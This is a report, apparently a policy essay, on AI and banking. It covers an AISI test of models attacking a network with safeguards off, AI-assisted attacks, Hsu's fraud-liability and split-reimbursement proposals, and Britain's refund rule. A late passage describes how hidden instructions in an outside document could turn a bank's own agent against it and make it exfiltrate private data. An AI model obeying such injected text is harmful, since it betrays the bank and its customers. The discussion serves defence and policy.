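- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which are meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks.
- No security team was watching the network. A large bank employs people to notice intruders and shut them out.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

The setup error is the hardest to judge. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that this access did not make the network easy. The newer models might still have succeeded less often without it.

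The missing safeguards may reassure banks only temporarily, because criminals can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI found in 2025 that these trailed the most capable models at cyber tasks by six to ten months, and it later measured a smaller gap. However, it cautioned that open models might not match the more recent jumps as quickly.

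The absence of defenders in the test matters more for a bank. According to the NCSC, AI attack tools are currently noisy and easy to detect, so a watchful security team might have caught the models long before they finished. The test showed that the models could find a way through a well-designed network when left alone for hours, but it did not measure how often defenders would have caught them.

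### Attacks so far and the outages of November 2026

Real attacks have lagged behind the tests, though the gap may be closing. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September 2026 software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but attacks had not risen to match. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gave no count (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

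The attackers used software built for security testing, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and thought that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This should reassure banks that keep all their systems in good order, including old servers that are easy to forget.

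None of these accounts names a bank that has suffered a serious attack run by AI. Such a case would have supported Warren's argument in June that banks were dangerously exposed, but she didn't cite one. She instead pointed out that financial firms had more data breaches than any other industry in 2025, and listed ransomware, attacks through suppliers and card skimming among the most common attacks. Serious AI-run attacks may still have happened, since a bank may not know that an intruder used AI and has little incentive to disclose it if it does.

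A series of technology failures in November 2026 looked to many people like the attack that regulators had feared. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, and on 13 November a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. On 16 November a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments for its customers and others sending money to related accounts. Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems the next day.

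The government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, as Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system around the same time, but that was a separate incident, and nobody has said publicly who was responsible.

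The JPMorgan fault was a small example of how trouble at one large bank can spread beyond its own customers. The bank fixed the fault before it caused anything worse than delays.

AI may have contributed indirectly to at least one of the failures. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems had not restarted properly after staff installed urgent fixes for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. AI had helped find those flaws. Banks face the same pressure to install fixes quickly, and a rushed fix can take a payment system offline even without an attack.

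## What Hsu asked banks and regulators to do, and what followed

Most of the advice Hsu gave banks would work against an ordinary con artist as well as a deepfake. In his July 2024 remarks on consumer fraud, Hsu suggested that banks should:

- confirm wire instructions, and check them with a party they already know
- add friction, such as a verification step that makes customers pause before paying somebody new
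- explain the limits of security codes sent by text message, and consider alternatives
- train staff to recognise unusual withdrawals or transfers and help the customers making them
- file suspicious activity reports on time, and keep the fraud, money-laundering and consumer-protection teams talking to each other
- use technology to flag suspicious activity and hold doubtful card payments until the customer confirms them.

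A call to the real finance chief would probably have stopped the Arup fraud, and a personal question did stop the attempt at Ferrari. Replacing text-message codes helps less with scams like these, because a stronger login keeps a thief out of an account but doesn't stop a real customer whom a caller has tricked into sending money.

In April 2024 Hsu had also said that fighting AI-driven fraud would probably take AI-driven defences. Community banks would have to get these largely from their core processors, so the OCC increased its contact with those companies. This approach had a modest precedent. Hsu had passed on community bankers' complaints about repeat fees on a single bounced payment, and the OCC understood that the largest core processors were taking steps to help banks deal with the fees.

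### Who should answer for AI

Hsu's larger proposal concerned who should pay when AI causes harm. He introduced it in June 2024 with a Canadian case. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him to book a flight and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline did not allow retroactive claims, so it refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, but a British Columbia tribunal ruled in Moffatt's favour.

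Hsu called the outcome straightforward but saw a problem behind it. He thought accountability works best when the people who must answer for an outcome are also the ones most able to change it. Only Air Canada had to pay, even though the AI platform, his term for the company that runs the underlying model, could fix the chatbot far more easily.

The example is weaker than Hsu suggested, because the tribunal put the cost on a company that could have prevented the mistake, even if the AI platform could have done more. Air Canada chose to put the chatbot on its website, and it could have tested the answers about refunds or sent customers to the written policy. Hsu himself criticised the airline for deploying a chatbot that gave clearly wrong answers.

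A company in Air Canada's position could try to negotiate a contract that makes its AI supplier share the cost of mistakes, or sue the supplier for negligence or a defective product. Hsu doubted that either would change much across the economy. He thought the history of networks, platforms and utilities showed that private lawsuits alone were unlikely to produce safe, competitive and fair results.

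His doubts apply even more strongly to fraud. When a cloned voice fools a bank's customer, the bank usually has no contract with the company that made the cloning software, and it may never learn which company to sue.

### Borrowing a model from cloud computing

Hsu wanted to adapt the shared responsibility model that cloud companies use. When a bank rents computing power, the provider might secure the buildings and machines while the bank controls who can see its data. The division depends on which service the bank buys.

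For AI, he proposed dividing duties across three layers: the infrastructure, the model and the application that people use. In a case like Moffatt's, the model company might have to limit how often its model invents answers, while the airline would have to supply the correct refund policy and test the result. Hsu did not list such duties himself. He said people would first have to agree on what each layer contains and on the types of arrangement between companies and their suppliers.

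He suggested that the new US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, could lead this work. Its consortium had more than 280 organisations, from the largest AI platforms to academic research teams, and he pointed out that a similar consortium had developed the basic protocols of the internet in the 1980s. The FSOC would coordinate the financial agencies, organise research, collect the industry's views and make recommendations to Congress. For enforcement, he mentioned split liability, self-regulatory bodies such as the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and membership networks such as those that run bank payments.

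The cloud comparison fits AI as a tool much better than AI as a weapon. Cloud arrangements divide duties between a supplier and a customer who both want the system to be secure. In a deepfake fraud, the AI platform's customer is the criminal, and the bank that loses money has no relationship with either. An agreed list of duties could still require the platform to screen its users, but somebody would have to impose that duty for the bank's benefit.

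Hsu still treated the idea as an open question fifteen months later. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, he wrote that it was worth considering whether and how the model might apply to AI.

### Splitting a $9,000 loss

Split liability would apply to companies that have no contract with each other. If a caller with a cloned voice tricked a customer into sending $9,000, the customer's bank and the receiving bank would each pay $4,500 under the British rule that Hsu described in April 2024. In Hsu's version for AI-enabled fraud, the two banks and the AI platform would each pay $3,000. The customer would get the money back either way, apart from a small deduction that the British rule allows.

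Hsu argued that this would protect customers and give the companies best able to prevent fraud a strong reason to do so. The platform's share of the loss rises from nothing to $3,000, but each bank's share falls from $4,500 to $3,000. A bank that could stop this fraud by spending $4,000 would save $500 under the British rule and lose $1,000 under Hsu's. Charging the platform therefore reduces fraud only if the platform prevents more of it than the banks stop preventing.

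Somebody would also have to prove that AI was used. Each bank would save $1,500 if the fraud counted as AI-enabled, so both would have a reason to say it was, and the platform would have a reason to deny it. Victims often cannot tell, and a phone call may leave no recording. Hsu's test was whether AI "plays a role in the fraud", which could cover anything from a live deepfake to an email tidied up by a chatbot. A gang might write its messages with one company's model and clone a voice with another's, and Hsu did not say how those companies would divide the third share.

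Freely downloadable models are a harder problem. If a criminal runs one on his own computer, no company operates it, so there is no AI platform in Hsu's sense. A rule could charge the developer instead, but the developer cannot see what the criminal is doing or cut off his access. If the rule charged nobody, the banks would again pay $4,500 each, and AI companies could escape liability by releasing their models for download.

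The proposal makes the most sense for companies that run voice-cloning services and know who their customers are. Such a company, like the commercial service Joanna Stern used to clone her voice, can require proof that the speaker agreed. Hsu noted that in February 2024 the FTC had proposed extending liability for AI-generated impersonation fraud to companies that provide AI platforms.

### The argument over making banks pay

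The Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade association for community banks, objected the next day. It said it would keep opposing wider liability for payments that customers had authorised, according to Independent Banker's *Hsu suggests banks should be liable for authorized transactions* (2024). It had already opposed unlimited liability for fraud on person-to-person payment apps and urged policymakers to focus on the fraudsters. The American Bankers Association, another trade group, took no position in its news report, ABA Banking Journal's *OCC's Hsu suggests requiring banks, AI companies to reimburse customers for fraud* (2024).

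Fraudsters are hard to pursue when they are abroad. Griffin (2025), in *Testimony for the Record*, told Congress that domestic lawsuits and asset freezes often do little to deter criminals overseas. She directs an Aspen Institute task force on scams that includes JPMorgan Chase, Google and Meta. The objection to unlimited liability is stronger, since one very large claim could badly hurt a small bank, but a rule can cap each claim, as Britain's does.

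Some consumer advocates wanted the United States to consider the British approach, and Hsu cited testimony that the National Consumer Law Center gave the Senate in February 2024. Senator Warren had gone further in 2022, urging the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to make banks reimburse customers whom criminals had tricked into paying. The argument for reimbursement is that a bank can slow or block a suspicious payment, while a frightened customer often cannot protect herself. Critics of the British rule predicted that refunds would make customers reckless and drive payment firms out of the market.

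### The British rule since October 2024

Britain has now tested some of these claims with a refund rule that took effect on 7 October 2024. It covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that make domestic bank transfers. The customer's bank must normally refund an eligible claim within five business days and can recover half from the receiving firm. The customer's bank can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were not careful enough, but it can do neither if a customer's vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves.

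The rule does not cover international payments or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. It also would not have helped a company the size of Arup.

When Hsu described the rule, the cap was £415,000 a claim. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator later lowered it to £85,000. The change makes little difference to most victims. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that more than 99 per cent of reimbursable claims and more than 95 per cent of reimbursable losses by value fall under the lower cap.

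Victims are getting more of their money back. Frontier Economics found that firms reimbursed 65 per cent of losses to authorised push payment fraud after the rule began, up from 54 per cent before. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher rate of 88 per cent for the first 18 months because it leaves out claims that the rule does not cover. The lower rate is closer to the share of all money lost to these scams that victims recover. Rates ranged from 21 to 94 per cent across firms, partly because firms kept records differently.

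The amount stolen also appears to have fallen. Frontier Economics estimated that monthly losses were about 21 per cent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. Firms had added payment holds, customer warnings, specialist fraud teams and closer monitoring of incoming money. Many of these are the kinds of friction and detection that Hsu recommended. Firms told the evaluators that the rule had prompted or sped up many of the changes.

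The rule applied to the whole market at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group of banks for comparison and relied partly on differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 per cent. This is consistent with firms responding to the new costs. But unusually high fraud rates often fall the next year even without a rule change, so the pattern probably exaggerates the rule's effect.

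Some criminals may have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses to international push payment scams against personal customers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. How much of this rise the rule caused makes a large difference to whether it was worth the money:

| Estimated annual effect | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in fraud that the evaluators could measure | £73 million |
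| Extra costs to banks and other payment firms | £44–56 million |
| Net benefit on those figures | £17–29 million |
| Likely further fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | £18 million |
| Growth in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | £39 million |
| Net result after including both | £4 million loss to £8 million gain |

Frontier Economics still thought the rule had probably done more good than harm, because fraud might otherwise have grown, partly through AI. That is plausible, but Frontier could not estimate how much more fraud there might have been.

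It also could not assess investment scams, the largest source of growth in American losses. Victims may take up to 18 months on average to report them, so many scams from the rule's first year were not yet in the data.

But push payment losses rose by 22 per cent in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The figures come from UK Finance, which counts a scam when the bank closes the case, so older investment scams may account for some of the increase. That explanation will become less convincing if losses keep rising, because fewer cases will date from before October 2024.

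There is little sign that refunds made customers careless. Firms rejected only 3 per cent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and that share has not risen. This evidence is weak, because only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, and those who didn't were unlikely to take more risks because of it. Some firms also told the evaluators that the standard of care was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless.

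The British rule avoids one of the main difficulties with Hsu's version because banks pay whether or not the criminal used AI. Its drawback is that technology companies pay nothing. UK Finance says two-thirds of push payment scams begin on tech platforms (Computer Weekly, *UK Finance 'shocked but not surprised' by rise in fraud*, 2026). UK Finance's members would benefit from sharing the bill, but the regulator's figures also support the complaint. Online platforms accounted for 69 per cent of cases and 30 per cent of losses, while calls and texts accounted for 12 per cent of cases and 31 per cent of losses.

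Judging by these figures, charging only the AI platform could leave out many of the companies able to stop a scam. A social media company can remove a fake investment ad without knowing whether AI wrote it, and a phone company can block a suspicious call without proving the voice is cloned.

In the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, managing director David Geale called for a "step-change" from technology and telecoms firms. The regulator said it would publish new data on which platforms fraudsters use. It also planned to consult formally on the reimbursement rule in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

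### American policy after Hsu

American officials continued to recommend many of Hsu's practical measures after he left office in February 2025. That April, Federal Reserve governor Barr called for some friction, closer checks on the recipients of large or unusual payments, and work with core processors to help small banks. He also wanted tougher penalties for criminals who use AI. He did not propose making banks or AI companies reimburse victims.

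In her September 2025 testimony, Griffin recommended that Congress clarify companies' duties to prevent scams and protect firms from lawsuits when they act reasonably and in good faith. Banks could then pause risky payments and exchange information about scams with companies in other industries. Hsu's plan would instead make it expensive for firms not to act. A law could combine the two approaches, but Griffin's recommendations did not include compulsory reimbursement.

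The USA PATRIOT Act already lets banks share customer and transaction data with each other without civil liability, as Qasim explains. Banks use this protection to pool signs of deepfakes and account takeovers and update their detection models. Griffin wanted clearer or wider protection that would also cover companies outside finance.

Regulators also changed how they treat banks' own use of AI. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk, which covers how banks test and control the models they use. The new guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are so new, and the agencies planned to ask for comments on them later, according to Hsu in StationLM's *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says* (2026). Hsu had argued in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* that uncertainty about model-risk rules was discouraging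 banks from adopting AI. In the revision, the agencies told banks that those rules did not apply to generative AI or AI agents, but did not say what should replace them.

On 2 September 2026 the Federal Reserve Board released updated resources to help institutions manage the cybersecurity risks and opportunities of the most advanced AI. Qasim describes the agencies' overall approach to AI as based on broad principles. The agencies were also revising their advice on outside suppliers, which matters most to small banks. In November 2026 they gave the public another month to comment on two draft documents on the subject, according to ABA Banking Journal.

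### From staged adoption to the danger of waiting

By April 2026, Hsu had become more worried that banks and regulators would adopt AI too slowly. He told the banking podcast Banking With Interest (2026) that this was now a greater risk than adopting it too quickly. Old computer systems can themselves become dangerous, and people who have never used AI tools will struggle to understand what those tools can do or how they fail. He still thought banks should not rush.

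In June 2024 Hsu had proposed stopping points between three stages of AI adoption. A bank would first use AI to provide information, then to assist staff, and finally let it act by itself. Before each new stage, the bank would have to show that it had suitable controls and that somebody was clearly accountable. He modelled the stages on electronic trading, where computers first informed traders, then helped them, and eventually placed the trades.

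In the interview, Hsu changed the emphasis of that plan without rejecting the rule that controls should come first. The change is clearest in his September 2025 essay. In 2024 he had used derivatives and crypto to warn against moving too fast. In the essay he wrote that the same two episodes had reinforced an instinct that sticking with the status quo is always prudent. He now thought waiting might have become imprudent, but he also warned against forcing AI into risk rules designed for other technologies.

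He had also become more specific about controls. According to StationLM, he doubted that a person could supervise an agent by approving each step, because agents act too quickly and people soon click "yes" without thinking. He wanted banks to build limits into the system around the agent, restricting what information it can see and which tools it can use, and to record each step so staff can trace mistakes. Other AI agents could check the agent's work continuously.

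These controls help guard against fraud and cyberattacks as well as ordinary mistakes. Hsu warned about agents that can read private information, receive instructions hidden in an outside document, and send data out of the bank. An attacker could use that combination to turn a bank's own AI agent against it. Removing any one of those abilities protects the bank considerably but makes the agent less useful.

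Hsu may have had a professional reason to favour faster adoption. OSFF London listed him in 2026 as an adviser to Anthropic, and if he already had that role when he made his recommendation, he was advising a company that would benefit from it. This does not make his argument wrong, and he acknowledged that using AI would be expensive. He expected continuous checking by other agents to use a lot of computing power, and doubted that banks' control costs would fall much.

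Community banks would find those costs hardest to bear. In his 2025 essay, Hsu encouraged them to adopt AI but expected them to depend especially heavily on outside suppliers. He also worried that the largest banks' methods could become the standard for all banks, including small ones that could not afford them.
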